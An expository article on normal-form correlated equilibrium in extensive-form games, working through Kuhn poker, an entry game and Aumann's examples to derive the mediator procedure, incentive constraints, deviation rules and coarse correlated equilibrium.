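# Correlated equilibrium in extensive-form games: the mediator and the normal-form definition

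## From a game tree to a table of complete plans

In a correlated equilibrium, the players of a game coordinate their choices through a trusted mediator. The mediator draws a combination of choices at random from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 for games in normal form, where a table lists what each player can do and what everyone gets from each combination.

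In poker, auctions and negotiations, people move in turn and respond to what they learn along the way. Game theorists draw such an interaction as a tree rather than a table and call it an extensive-form game. According to *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn et al., 2025), the most direct way to extend Aumann's definition to these games is for the mediator to recommend a complete plan for the entire game to each player before anyone moves. A distribution over these recommendations that meets the equilibrium condition is called a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE). The name comes from the table, sometimes an enormous one, that results from treating the choice of a whole plan as a single move.

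### The tree, and who knows what

Play starts at the root of the tree and follows one branch at a time to an end point, where each player collects a payoff. At every earlier node, either a player picks the next branch or chance does, with fixed probabilities that everyone knows. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) treats chance as an extra, fictitious player and uses Kuhn poker, a toy game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950, as a running example. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each ante $1 and chance deals each of them a card, so there are six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. Player 1 then checks or bets $1. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 either checks, which ends the hand, or bets $1, and then player 1 folds or calls. Each deal can end in five ways, so the tree has 30 end points.

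Neither player sees the other's card. When player 1 holds the Queen, player 2 may have the Jack or the King, and these are two different nodes of the tree that look the same to player 1. An information set is a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Every node in an information set must have the same available moves, since otherwise the player could use the moves to tell the nodes apart. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. Player 1 can hold any of three cards and be either opening or facing a bet, and player 2 can hold any of three cards and have seen either a check or a bet.

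Nearly all work on extensive-form games assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they once knew or did. A game has perfect recall if, for any two nodes in the same information set, the paths from the root contain the same sequence of the moving player's own information sets and moves. If the sequences differed, a player who remembered them could tell the nodes apart, so the nodes would not belong in one information set.

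Cheval and colleagues show how a game can fail to have perfect recall. In their example, chance makes a job applicant strong or weak, the applicant (who knows which) sends an eager or a generic cover letter, and the company sees only the letter before it accepts or rejects the applicant. This game has perfect recall, but it loses it if the company, instead of chance, chooses the applicant's type at the root and nothing else changes. When the eager letter arrives, the company still cannot distinguish a strong applicant from a weak one, even though it chose the type, so it must have forgotten its own move.

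### Plans and the normal form

A plan, or pure strategy, specifies one move at each of a player's information sets. The number of plans is therefore the product of the numbers of moves available at those sets. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has six information sets with two moves each, so they have 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 plans.

If player 1 plans to bet with the King, player 1 will never check with the King and then face a bet, but a full plan still includes a move for that situation. A reduced plan omits the moves at information sets that the plan's own earlier moves make unreachable. For each card, player 1 then has three options (bet, check and then fold, or check and then call), so the 64 full plans shrink to 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 reduced plans. Player 2 never moves twice in one hand, so no moves can be omitted and all 64 of player 2's plans remain.

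A joint plan consists of one plan for each player. Once it is fixed, the only thing still open is what chance will do, and one can therefore work out what each player should expect to get. With two players, the normal form has a row for each plan of player 1 and a column for each plan of player 2, and the cell where they cross contains both expected payoffs. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, write player *i*'s expected payoff from a joint plan *s* as

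$$U_i(s)=\sum_{z} p_c(z)\,u_i(z)\prod_{j}\chi_j(s_j,z).$$

Here *z* runs over the end points of the tree, $p_c(z)$ is the product of the chance probabilities on the path to *z*, and $u_i(z)$ is player *i*'s payoff there. The factor $\chi_j(s_j,z)$ is 1 if player *j*'s plan picks the move leading towards *z* at each of *j*'s information sets on the path, and 0 otherwise. The product is zero if any player's factor is zero, so the sum covers only the end points that the joint plan permits and weights the payoff at each by $p_c(z)$.

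In one joint plan for Kuhn poker, player 1 always bets, and player 2 calls with the King or the Queen and folds the Jack. Under this plan, play can end at only six of the 30 end points, one for each deal. In the two deals that give player 2 the Jack, player 1 wins $1. In the other four, player 2 calls, and player 1 wins $2 with the King against the Queen and loses $2 in each of the other three. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so player 1's expected payoff over the six deals is −2/6 = −1/3. Player 2's is +1/3, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Filling in the table requires this calculation for every pair of plans.

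The size of the table depends on what players know as well as on how many moves they have. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, gives two small trees with the same four payoffs at their end points. In each, player 1 makes one of two moves, and then player 2 makes one of two moves. If player 2 cannot see the first move, player 2 has one information set and two plans, so the table is two by two. If player 2 can see it, there are two information sets and four plans, two that make the same move regardless of what player 1 did and two that respond to it. The table then has eight cells, although the tree still has four end points.

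### The entry game

The entry game is a slightly richer example, with both an early exit and a conflict over who gets the better deal. Player 1 first chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and gives each player *w*, which can be any number. After In, both players choose X or Y at the same time. They get 2 each if both choose X and 14 each if both choose Y. If their choices differ, the one who chose X gets 17 and the other gets 11. The part after In is a version of the game Chicken. Each player does best by choosing X while the other chooses Y, but if both choose X, they get by far the worst result.

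A tree in which one player moves at each node has no direct way to show two people moving at once. The usual device is to put player 1's choice of X or Y first and hide it from player 2, whose single information set then contains two nodes. Player 1 has two information sets, the root and the choice after In, and so has four plans:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 plans X | Player 2 plans Y |
|---|---|---|
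| Out, and X after In | (*w*, *w*) | (*w*, *w*) |
| Out, and Y after In | (*w*, *w*) | (*w*, *w*) |
| In, then X | (2, 2) | (17, 11) |
| In, then Y | (11, 17) | (14, 14) |

Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell. The game has no chance moves, so each joint plan leads to exactly one end point and no averaging is needed. The top two rows are identical because player 1's choice between X and Y has no effect after Out. Merging these rows leaves player 1 with three reduced plans: Out, In-then-X and In-then-Y.

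### How fast the table grows

As Farina points out, any concept defined for normal-form games, including Nash and correlated equilibrium, can be applied to the tree through this table without further work. But the number of plans is exponential in the size of the tree.

Suppose that chance deals each of two players one of 20 private signals, and that each player, having seen only their own signal, picks one of two actions. There are 20 × 20 = 400 possible deals and four pairs of actions after each, so the tree has only 1,600 end points. But a plan has to name an action for each of the 20 signals, so each player has 2<sup>20</sup> plans, or 1,048,576. There are 2<sup>40</sup> joint plans, about 1.1 trillion, and each cell of the table is an average over 400 deals. Using reduced plans doesn't shrink the table, because each player moves only once. Adding a 21st signal for each player would bring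 the tree to 1,764 end points and multiply the number of cells by four. Writing out and solving the table is infeasible even for games much smaller than real poker.

### Mixing without a mediator

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own plans. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which predates Aumann's equilibrium concept, defines an equilibrium as a combination of mixed strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy maximises that player's expected payoff given the others' strategies. Only deviations to single plans need checking, since a mixture of plans cannot do better than the best plan in it. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. This includes finite extensive-form games, because their normal forms are finite tables.

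The part of the entry game after In has three Nash equilibria. Player 1 plays X and player 2 plays Y, player 1 plays Y and player 2 plays X, or each plays X with probability 1/4. In the mixed equilibrium, X gives 2 × 1/4 + 17 × 3/4 and Y gives 11 × 1/4 + 14 × 3/4, both equal to 13.25, so neither player has a reason to change the odds. Player 1 will enter only if entering gives at least *w*, the payoff from Out. Entry followed by the first equilibrium is therefore an equilibrium of the full game only if *w* is at most 17. The limit is 11 for the second and 13.25 for the mixed one. Player 1 can also choose Out in equilibrium whenever *w* is at least 11, provided that player 2 plans X, because entering would then give player 1 at most 11.

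A player can also randomise by drawing a move at each information set when play arrives there, independently of earlier draws, instead of drawing a whole plan at the start. This is called a behaviour strategy. Nash found it more satisfactory to solve a three-man poker game with behaviour strategies than in normal form, because many different mixtures of plans produce the same behaviour. Kuhn's theorem of 1953 establishes that in a game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each end point with the same probability whatever the other players do, and vice versa. Kuhn also proved that a game in which every mixed strategy has such a counterpart must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) note in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks omit this half of the result.

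The conversion uses conditional probabilities. If player 1 in the entry game draws Out with probability 1/2 and In-then-X and In-then-Y with probability 1/4 each, the matching behaviour strategy enters with probability 1/2 and, after entering, plays X with probability 1/2. In the game with 20 signals, a mixed strategy takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 numbers to write down, while a behaviour strategy takes only 20, one for each signal.

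Neither kind of randomising can link one player's choices to another's. Nash assumed that each participant acts "independently, without collaboration or communication", so the probability of a joint plan is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose that the two players in the entry game, once in, want player 1 to play X and player 2 to play Y half the time, and the reverse the other half. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which player 1 and player 2 play X. They must never both play X, so *pq* = 0, which means *p* or *q* must be zero. One player therefore never plays X, and one of the two outcomes they wanted never happens.

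Kuhn's theorem replaces one player's mixture with a behaviour strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. Applying it to each player separately still gives independent draws, so it cannot correlate the players' plans. A distribution that correlates them can need a separate probability for each joint plan. In the game with 20 signals, that is up to 2<sup>40</sup> − 1 numbers, compared with 40 for two behaviour strategies together. To play by such a distribution, the players need a random event outside the tree that can influence both of their choices.

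## What the mediator does, step by step

Independent draws could not give the players in the entry game an even split between the two outcomes they wanted. A mediator, who can be a person or a machine, can arrange it with one toss of a coin. Suppose that Out gives each player *w* = 10. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The mediator announces a probability distribution over joint plans. Here two joint plans have probability 1/2 each: In-then-X for player 1 with Y for player 2, and In-then-Y for player 1 with X for player 2.
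2. The mediator draws one joint plan from this distribution and keeps the result secret.
3. The mediator tells each player their own part of it and nothing else. Player 1 might hear "In, then X" while player 2 hears "Y".
4. The mediator falls silent for the rest of the game.
5. The players play the game. Each can follow the recommended plan or use any other.

If player 1 hears In-then-Y, player 2 must have heard X. Obeying gives player 1 a payoff of 11, compared with 10 from Out and 2 from In-then-X. After hearing In-then-X, player 1 gets 17 by obeying and at most 14 otherwise. Player 2 gets 17 by obeying when told X, rather than 14, and 11 by obeying when told Y, rather than 2. Neither player can therefore gain by disobeying. Each player's expected payoff before the draw is 14.

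The fifth step gives a disobedient player a lot of freedom. In *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023) distinguish several kinds of correlated equilibrium by what players can learn from the mediator before deviating. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, players see their whole recommended plan and can then switch to any other plan, whereas in a coarse correlated equilibrium they must decide whether to deviate without seeing any of it.

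### What the mediator cannot do

In the normal-form definition, the mediator acts only before the first move. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) compares this to a board game whose rules the players must follow strictly, so that no mediator can step in once play has begun. The mediator does not see the play and cannot send further messages. If player 1 hears "In, then X" but chooses Out, the mediator does not find out. In *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008), by contrast, the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies.

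The mediator does not learn the outcomes of chance moves either, so in Kuhn poker it has to recommend a plan that covers every card player 1 could hold, such as betting with the King, checking and then calling with the Queen, and checking and then folding with the Jack. A mediator who could see the cards might instead advise player 1 to bet because player 2 holds the Jack. Player 1 cannot report a card to the mediator and ask for advice. Players do send such reports in a communication equilibrium, another concept that Forges and Ray review, and they then need a reason to report honestly as well as to obey.

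The mediator also cannot force anyone to obey. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who defects alone would give each player 3 on average, more than they get from mutual cooperation. But the player told to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so that player will disobey, and the arrangement is not an equilibrium.

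The normal-form mediator also cannot punish disobedience, because the players already have their whole plans and there is nothing left to withhold. Any penalty has to come from the other players, whose plans can include hostile replies to moves they observe. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, by contrast, players who disobey receive no more recommendations, according to *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020).

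The mediator can therefore influence the players only through what they know. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) write in *Extreme Equilibria* that one attraction of correlated equilibrium is that a mediator can get players to follow correlated strategies without outside enforcement.

### Aumann's example of 1974

The concept did not originally involve a mediator. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), Aumann let players base their choices on events outside the game, such as horse races and elections. The article was mainly about events to which people assign different probabilities, and treated agreed probabilities as a special case. Forges and Ray point out that no mediator explicitly appears in it. They credit the name "correlated equilibrium" to an article Robert Rosenthal published the same year, but he had already used the term in the title of a discussion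 paper, *Correlated Equilibria in Some Classes of Two-Person Games* (1973).

In one of Aumann's examples, two players each choose one of three moves at the same time, so a plan is a single move. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (6, 6) | (0, 0) | (2, 7) |
| Middle | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (3, 0) |
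| Bottom | (7, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, the players choose Middle and Centre and get 4 each. In the second, player 1 plays Top with probability 2/3 and Bottom with probability 1/3, and player 2 does the same with Left and Right. Top then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Bottom gives 7 × 2/3, which is also 14/3, and Middle gives 1. The same payoffs apply to player 2. In the third, both players mix all three moves and get 56/23 each, or about 2.43. Neither player can therefore expect more than 14/3 in any Nash equilibrium.

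Aumann adds a random device with three equally likely outputs, A, B and C. Player 1 learns only whether the output is A, and player 2 learns only whether it is C. Player 1 plays Bottom after A and Top otherwise. Player 2 plays Right after C and Left otherwise. Output A therefore leads to Bottom and Left, with payoffs (7, 2), B to Top and Left, with payoffs (6, 6), and C to Top and Right, with payoffs (2, 7). Each player's expected payoff is (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5.

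For this to be an equilibrium, neither player can have a better reply to what they have learned. If player 1 learns that the output is A, it cannot be C, so player 2 will play Left. If player 1 learns that it is not A, then B and C are equally likely, and so are Left and Right. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| Player 1 learns | Player 2 plays | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 6 | 0 | **7** |
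| Not A | Left or Right, each with probability 1/2 | **4** | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Player 1 does best by playing Bottom after A and Top otherwise, as the arrangement requires. The game is symmetric, so the same figures apply to player 2, with C in place of A. Each player's expected payoff is 5, more than in any Nash equilibrium.

A mediator can replace the device by drawing Bottom-Left, Top-Left or Top-Right with probability 1/3 each and privately recommending to each player their own move. Player 1 hears "Bottom" exactly when the device would have produced A, and so has the same information as before. The same kind of replacement works for any outside signals.

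### Why the distribution is public

When player 1 hears "Top", the right response depends on how likely player 2 is to have heard "Left", which player 1 can calculate from the announced distribution. Top-Left and Top-Right each have probability 1/3, so the probability of Left given Top is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. Top is player 1's best move only if that probability is between 1/7 and 2/3. Below 1/7, Middle is better, and above 2/3, Bottom is better.

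The announcement also has to be true. Suppose the mediator drew Top-Left 80% of the time and the other two joint plans 10% of the time each. If both players obeyed, each would get 5.7 on average, which is more than 5. But if player 1 knew this distribution and heard "Top", he would believe that player 2 had heard "Left" with probability 8/9. Bottom would then give player 1 about 6.2 and Top only about 5.6, so he would disobey. A mediator could still get each player 5.7 by announcing equal probabilities and secretly using this distribution, but the definition excludes this because obeying must be best for each player under the distribution the mediator actually uses.

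Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, combined public and private information in the same way in the laboratory. They publicly announced the distributions and gave subjects playing Chicken private recommendations drawn from them.

### Why the messages are private

If the mediator in Aumann's example read the whole joint plan aloud, one of the players would gain by disobeying. After "Top-Left", player 1 would switch to Bottom and get 7 instead of 6. After "Bottom-Left", player 2 would switch to Centre and get 3 instead of 2. After "Top-Right", player 1 would switch to Middle and get 3 instead of 2. The players obey the private recommendations only because player 1, when told "Top", and player 2, when told "Left", cannot be sure what the other will do.

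Once the mediator publicly announces a joint plan, each player knows what the others will do if they obey. They will all obey only if each player's plan is a best reply to the others' plans. Every joint plan that the mediator announces with positive probability must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, so the mediator is running a lottery over Nash equilibria.

A less explicit announcement, such as a colour, would not help. The players could then draw their own plans independently, using odds that depend on the colour. Everyone has the same information after each colour, so the players' mixed strategies must again form a Nash equilibrium. The lottery can now include mixed equilibria, but in Aumann's game it still cannot give both players more than 14/3, because their payoffs in a Nash equilibrium never total more than 28/3.

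Every lottery over Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, as Aumann noted in 1987, even if the mediator tells each player only their own plan. A player may not know which equilibrium the lottery picked, but their plan is a best reply in every equilibrium that could have produced it, so it is also a best reply on average. The coin toss in the entry game is such a lottery. There, each player can work out the other's plan from their own, so the mediator could just as well have announced both plans.

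Public announcements can achieve more if the players first send private messages to the mediator. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* reports that this procedure can generate any correlated equilibrium distribution. The article compares it to an election, in which people vote privately and then see a public result. Voters who act on both the result and their own vote are using information that others don't have. The normal-form mediator receives no messages, so it has to create differences in information by telling the players different things.

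### When correlation can help

Removing Middle and Centre from Aumann's game leaves the version of Chicken that Aumann used in 1987. Bottom-Left and Top-Right are then Nash equilibria, and each player gets 7 in one of them. The mediator's distribution therefore no longer gives both players more than every Nash equilibrium does, but their payoffs add up to 10, which is more than any lottery over Nash equilibria can give. The payoffs add up to 9 in each of the two pure equilibria and to 28/3, about 9.3, in the mixed one.

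In other games, a mediator does not help the players. Forges and Ray recount that Aumann's 1974 article shows that correlation cannot raise both players' payoffs above their Nash payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. They also describe Liu's 1996 result that when firms choose how much to produce, with linear demand and constant marginal costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the unique Nash equilibrium.

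Rudov and colleagues show that a Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise can usually be improved on. The argument is simplest when each of *n* players has two moves and all *n* randomise. The correlated equilibria form a convex set with flat sides and corners, and any objective that is linear in the probabilities, such as the players' total payoff, reaches its maximum at a corner. The set has at most 2*n* incentive constraints, one for each move the mediator might recommend to each player. By a standard result in linear programming, a distribution at a corner therefore gives positive probability to at most 2*n* + 1 combinations of moves. But when everyone randomises, all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations have positive probability. With three players there are eight combinations, and a distribution at a corner gives positive probability to at most seven. The Nash equilibrium is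 therefore not at a corner, and some other correlated equilibrium does better unless the objective has several maxima.

Rudov and colleagues extend this to larger sets of moves and to games in which only some of the players randomise. The improvement may not need a mediator, since the better equilibrium can be another Nash equilibrium with less randomisation. The general result applies to generic games, meaning almost all possible payoff tables, so it does not automatically hold for the tables that come from game trees. Those tables are not typical, because different plans often lead to the same end point, as the two plans that begin with Out do in the entry game, and many cells must therefore have identical payoffs.

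## The incentive constraint: obeying must be best in expectation

To check Aumann's three-by-three example, one works out, for each recommendation a player might receive, how likely each of the other player's recommendations is, and then compares the expected payoff from obeying with the expected payoff from each alternative. A normal-form correlated equilibrium must pass the same check, except that the recommendations and alternatives are whole plans instead of single moves.

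Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the probability that the mediator draws the joint plan $\tau$. Write $\tau_i$ for player *i*'s part of it and $\tau_{-i}$ for everyone else's. Player *i* hears the plan $s_i$ with probability

$$\mu_i(s_i)=\sum_{\tau:\,\tau_i=s_i}\mu(\tau).$$

After hearing $s_i$, player *i* believes that the mediator drew a particular $\tau$ containing $s_i$ with probability $\mu(\tau)/\mu_i(s_i)$. Obeying is best if, for every alternative plan $s_i'$,

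$$\sum_{\tau:\,\tau_i=s_i}\frac{\mu(\tau)}{\mu_i(s_i)}\,U_i(\tau)\;\ge\;\sum_{\tau:\,\tau_i=s_i}\frac{\mu(\tau)}{\mu_i(s_i)}\,U_i(s_i',\tau_{-i}).$$

The left side is the expected payoff from obeying, and the right side is the expected payoff from switching to $s_i'$ while the others obey. The probabilities are the same on both sides because switching changes neither what player *i* knows nor what the others do.

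Every term has the same positive divisor, $\mu_i(s_i)$. Multiplying both sides by it removes the division, and moving everything to one side gives the incentive constraint:

$$R_i(s_i,s_i')=\sum_{\tau:\,\tau_i=s_i}\mu(\tau)\,\bigl[U_i(s_i',\tau_{-i})-U_i(\tau)\bigr]\;\le\;0.$$

Aumann took this step for two-player payoff tables in 1987, and Cheval and colleagues use the resulting inequality to define an NFCE in extensive-form games. A distribution $\mu$ is an NFCE if the inequality holds for every player *i*, every recommended plan $s_i$ and every alternative $s_i'$.

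The multiplied form also covers plans that the mediator never recommends. The conditional probabilities for such a plan are undefined because they would require dividing by zero. But every $\mu(\tau)$ in the plan's incentive constraint is zero, so the constraint holds automatically.

The quantity $R_i(s_i,s_i')$ is the amount player *i* expects to gain, before the draw, by playing $s_i'$ whenever they hear $s_i$. It is the gain from switching multiplied by the probability of hearing $s_i$. If player *i* hears $s_i$ a tenth of the time and would gain 5 by switching on those occasions, $R_i(s_i,s_i')$ is 0.5.

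The alternative can be any complete plan, so the constraint also covers players who obey at some information sets and disobey at others. In Kuhn poker, player 1 might follow the mediator's advice with the Jack and the Queen but always bet with the King, and this combination is itself a complete plan. Player 1 has 27 reduced plans and player 2 has 64 plans, which gives 27 × 26 + 64 × 63 = 4,734 constraints for a game with 30 end points.

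### The entry game with a third joint plan

In the entry game, the coin toss between (X, Y) and (Y, X) gave each player 14 on average, and player 1 was willing to obey because Out paid only 10. If Out pays 12, the coin toss is no longer a correlated equilibrium, because when player 1 is told to play In and then Y, obeying pays 11 and Out pays 12.

The mediator can make that recommendation more attractive by sometimes telling both players to choose Y, which gives them 14 each. Suppose the mediator always recommends In and draws (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y) with probabilities *p*, *p* and 1 − 2*p*. Each player's average payoff is 17*p* + 11*p* + 14(1 − 2*p*) = 14, whatever *p* is.

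Take *p* = 1/3. If player 1 hears In-then-X, player 2 must have heard Y, so obeying pays 17 and switching to Y pays 14. If player 1 hears In-then-Y, player 2 is equally likely to have heard X or Y. Obeying then pays (11 + 14)/2 = 12.5 on average, switching to X pays (2 + 17)/2 = 9.5, and leaving pays *w*. Player 1 therefore obeys if *w* = 12 but leaves if *w* = 13. In the second case, the incentive constraint for switching from In-then-Y to Out fails, because its left side is

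$$\tfrac13(13-11)+\tfrac13(13-14)=\tfrac13>0.$$

Player 1 leaves after hearing In-then-Y, even though the arrangement yields 14 on average and Out yields only 13. The average includes the 17 that comes with the recommendation In-then-X, which Player 1 now knows is no longer available. Player 2 also expects only 12.5 after hearing Y, but cannot leave and does worse by switching to X.

The arrangement works again at *w* = 13 if the mediator lowers *p*. After In-then-Y, player 1 must not gain by leaving or by switching to X. The two constraints are

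$$p(13-11)+(1-2p)(13-14)\le 0,\qquad p(2-11)+(1-2p)(17-14)\le 0.$$

They simplify to *p* ≤ 1/4 and *p* ≥ 1/5. Player 2's constraint after hearing Y also requires *p* ≥ 1/5, and the constraints after X hold for every *p*. Any *p* from 1/5 to 1/4 therefore gives an equilibrium. The table shows what player 1 faces after hearing In-then-Y.

| *p* | Chance that player 2 heard X | Obey | Switch to In-then-X | Best choice if *w* = 13 |
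|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 11 | 2 | Out |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 12.5 | 9.5 | Out |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 13 | 12 | Obey (tied with Out) |
| 1/5 | 1/4 | 13.25 | 13.25 | Obey (tied with X) |
| 1/10 | 1/9 | 13.67 | 15.33 | In-then-X |

As *p* falls, hearing Y is less disappointing for player 1, because player 2 is more likely to have heard Y too. But a player who is fairly sure that the other will choose Y wants to choose X. The definition allows ties, so both ends of the range qualify. At any *p* strictly between them, player 1 strictly prefers to obey.

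If *w* is higher than 13.25, no distribution avoids this conflict, and no NFCE ever recommends In-then-Y. Let *q* be the probability that player 2 heard X, given that player 1 heard In-then-Y. Obeying pays 14 − 3*q* and switching to X pays 17 − 15*q*, so obeying can be best only if *q* is at least 1/4. Obeying then pays at most 13.25. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, by contrast, player 1 would learn the recommended second move only after entering, when it is too late to leave.

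The payoffs 2, 11, 14 and 17 come from a laboratory version of Chicken that Forges and Ray describe. The experimenters chose them so that, at *p* = 1/3, a player loses the same amount by disobeying either recommendation. The loss is 17 − 14 = 3 after X and 12.5 − 9.5 = 3 after Y.

### Deviation rules

The incentive constraint covers one recommendation and one replacement at a time. A player could instead decide in advance how to respond to every possible recommendation. A deviation rule $\phi_i$ assigns a replacement plan $\phi_i(s_i)$ to every plan $s_i$, and it can leave some recommendations unchanged. Aumann's 1987 definition uses deviations of this kind. They depend only on the recommendation, because a player cannot react to differences that the recommendation does not reveal.

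With deviation rules, the definition becomes that no rule raises any player's expected payoff before the draw:

$$\sum_{\tau}\mu(\tau)\,\bigl[U_i(\phi_i(\tau_i),\tau_{-i})-U_i(\tau)\bigr]\le 0\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every rule } \phi_i.$$

To see that this is equivalent to the incentive constraints, group the joint plans by what they recommend to player *i*. The left side then becomes

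$$\sum_{s_i}R_i(s_i,\phi_i(s_i)).$$

If every incentive constraint holds, no term in this sum is positive, so the sum isn't positive either. Conversely, suppose no rule is profitable. For any pair $s_i$ and $s_i'$, consider the rule that replaces $s_i$ with $s_i'$ and leaves every other recommendation unchanged. All the other terms are zero, so the rule's gain is $R_i(s_i,s_i')$, which therefore cannot be positive.

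In the entry game with *p* = 1/3 and *w* = 13, player 1 can profit from the rule of leaving after hearing In-then-Y and obeying otherwise. This rule gives an expected payoff of 17 × 1/3 + 13 × 2/3, or about 14.33, compared with 14 from always obeying. The gain of 1/3 equals the amount by which the incentive constraint failed.

The equivalence greatly reduces the number of conditions to check. A player with *m* plans has *m<sup>m</sup>* deviation rules but only *m*(*m* − 1) pairs of different plans. Player 1 in Kuhn poker has 27 reduced plans, which give more than 10<sup>38</sup> rules but only 702 pairs.

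Players could also randomise their disobedience. On hearing $s_i$, player *i* might switch to $s_i'$ with probability $q(s_i'\mid s_i)$, using a private coin unrelated to the mediator's draw. The expected gain is

$$\sum_{s_i}\sum_{s_i'}q(s_i'\mid s_i)\,R_i(s_i,s_i').$$

For each recommendation, the expected gain from a random replacement is an average of the gains from definite replacements, so no random replacement is profitable unless a definite one is, as with Nash equilibrium. In the example, a player who tosses a coin to decide whether to leave after being recommended In-then-Y gains 1/6, half as much as one who always leaves. By Kuhn's theorem, randomising during play can't do better than the best definite replacement either.

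### Deciding before the recommendation

Players in a coarse correlated equilibrium decide whether to obey before they hear anything. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, considered a broad class of correlation schemes that included Aumann's. Forges and Ray trace the concept to this article, though the name came much later, in a 2004 book by Peyton Young. Each player either commits to carrying out whatever the mediator recommends or gives up the recommendation and picks a plan independently. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if committing is best for each player when the others commit:

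$$\sum_{\tau}\mu(\tau)\,\bigl[U_i(s_i',\tau_{-i})-U_i(\tau)\bigr]\le 0\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every plan } s_i'.$$

The sum now runs over all joint plans instead of only those that contain a particular recommendation. It equals the sum of $R_i(s_i,s_i')$ over all recommendations $s_i$, with the replacement $s_i'$ held fixed. If every term satisfies its own constraint, the total does too, so every NFCE is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. The coarse definition covers only deviation rules that assign the same plan to every recommendation.

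The converse fails in the entry game with *p* = 1/3 and *w* = 13. Before hearing anything, player 1 expects 14 from committing and 13 from Out. Player 2 will hear X with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3, so player 1 expects 2 × 1/3 + 17 × 2/3 = 12 from always playing In-then-X and 11 × 1/3 + 14 × 2/3 = 13 from always playing In-then-Y. Player 2 expects 14 from committing, 12 from always choosing X and 13 from always choosing Y. Both players therefore commit, and the distribution passes the coarse test, but it fails the full test because player 1 would prefer Out after hearing In-then-Y.

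This happens because the gain from Out depends on the recommendation. Leaving after In-then-X contributes (13 − 17)/3 = −4/3 to the expected gain, and leaving after In-then-Y contributes +1/3. The coarse test uses only their sum, −1, while under the full test player 1 can choose to leave after In-then-Y but not after In-then-X, for an expected gain of 1/3.

This cannot happen when every player has only two plans, as Forges and Ray note. If the plans are A and B, the fixed deviation "always A" differs from obeying only when the mediator recommends B, so it gains as much as switching from B to A. In the entry game, player 1 has a third plan, Out.

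The gap between the two definitions can be large. Forges and Ray reproduce an example from Moulin and Vial in which two players each choose one of three moves at the same time:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Middle | (1, 4) | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 7) |

Top is better for player 1 than Bottom whatever player 2 does. A mediator in an NFCE can never recommend Bottom, because player 1 would always switch to Top. With Bottom ruled out, Left is better for player 2 than either alternative, and player 1's best move is then Top. The only correlated equilibrium is Top-Left, which gives each player a payoff of 3.

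If the mediator draws Top-Left, Middle-Centre and Bottom-Right with probability 1/3 each, committing gives each player an expected payoff of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. A player who opts out can get at most 8/3, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It depends on player 1 playing Bottom when told to, for a payoff of 2, despite knowing that player 2 will choose Right and that Top would give 4.

The players therefore need some way to bind themselves, which the full definition does not require. When they have one, the weaker concept can be useful. According to Forges and Ray, Moulin and colleagues (2014) found that coarse correlated equilibria bring substantial improvements in a class of duopoly and public-good games where ordinary correlated equilibria offer nothing beyond Nash equilibrium.

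### The shape of the set of equilibria

For a given game, the payoffs in the incentive constraint are fixed numbers, and the only unknowns are the probabilities $\mu(\tau)$. These probabilities are never multiplied together, so every constraint is linear. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to 1, and these conditions are linear too. The set of equilibria is therefore a convex polytope, which has flat sides and corners.

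Convexity means that mixing two equilibria gives another. Suppose $\mu$ and $\nu$ are NFCEs, and the mediator secretly uses $\mu$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\nu$ otherwise. The left side of each incentive constraint is then $\lambda$ times its value under $\mu$ plus $1-\lambda$ times its value under $\nu$. Neither value is positive, so the mixture satisfies the constraint too.

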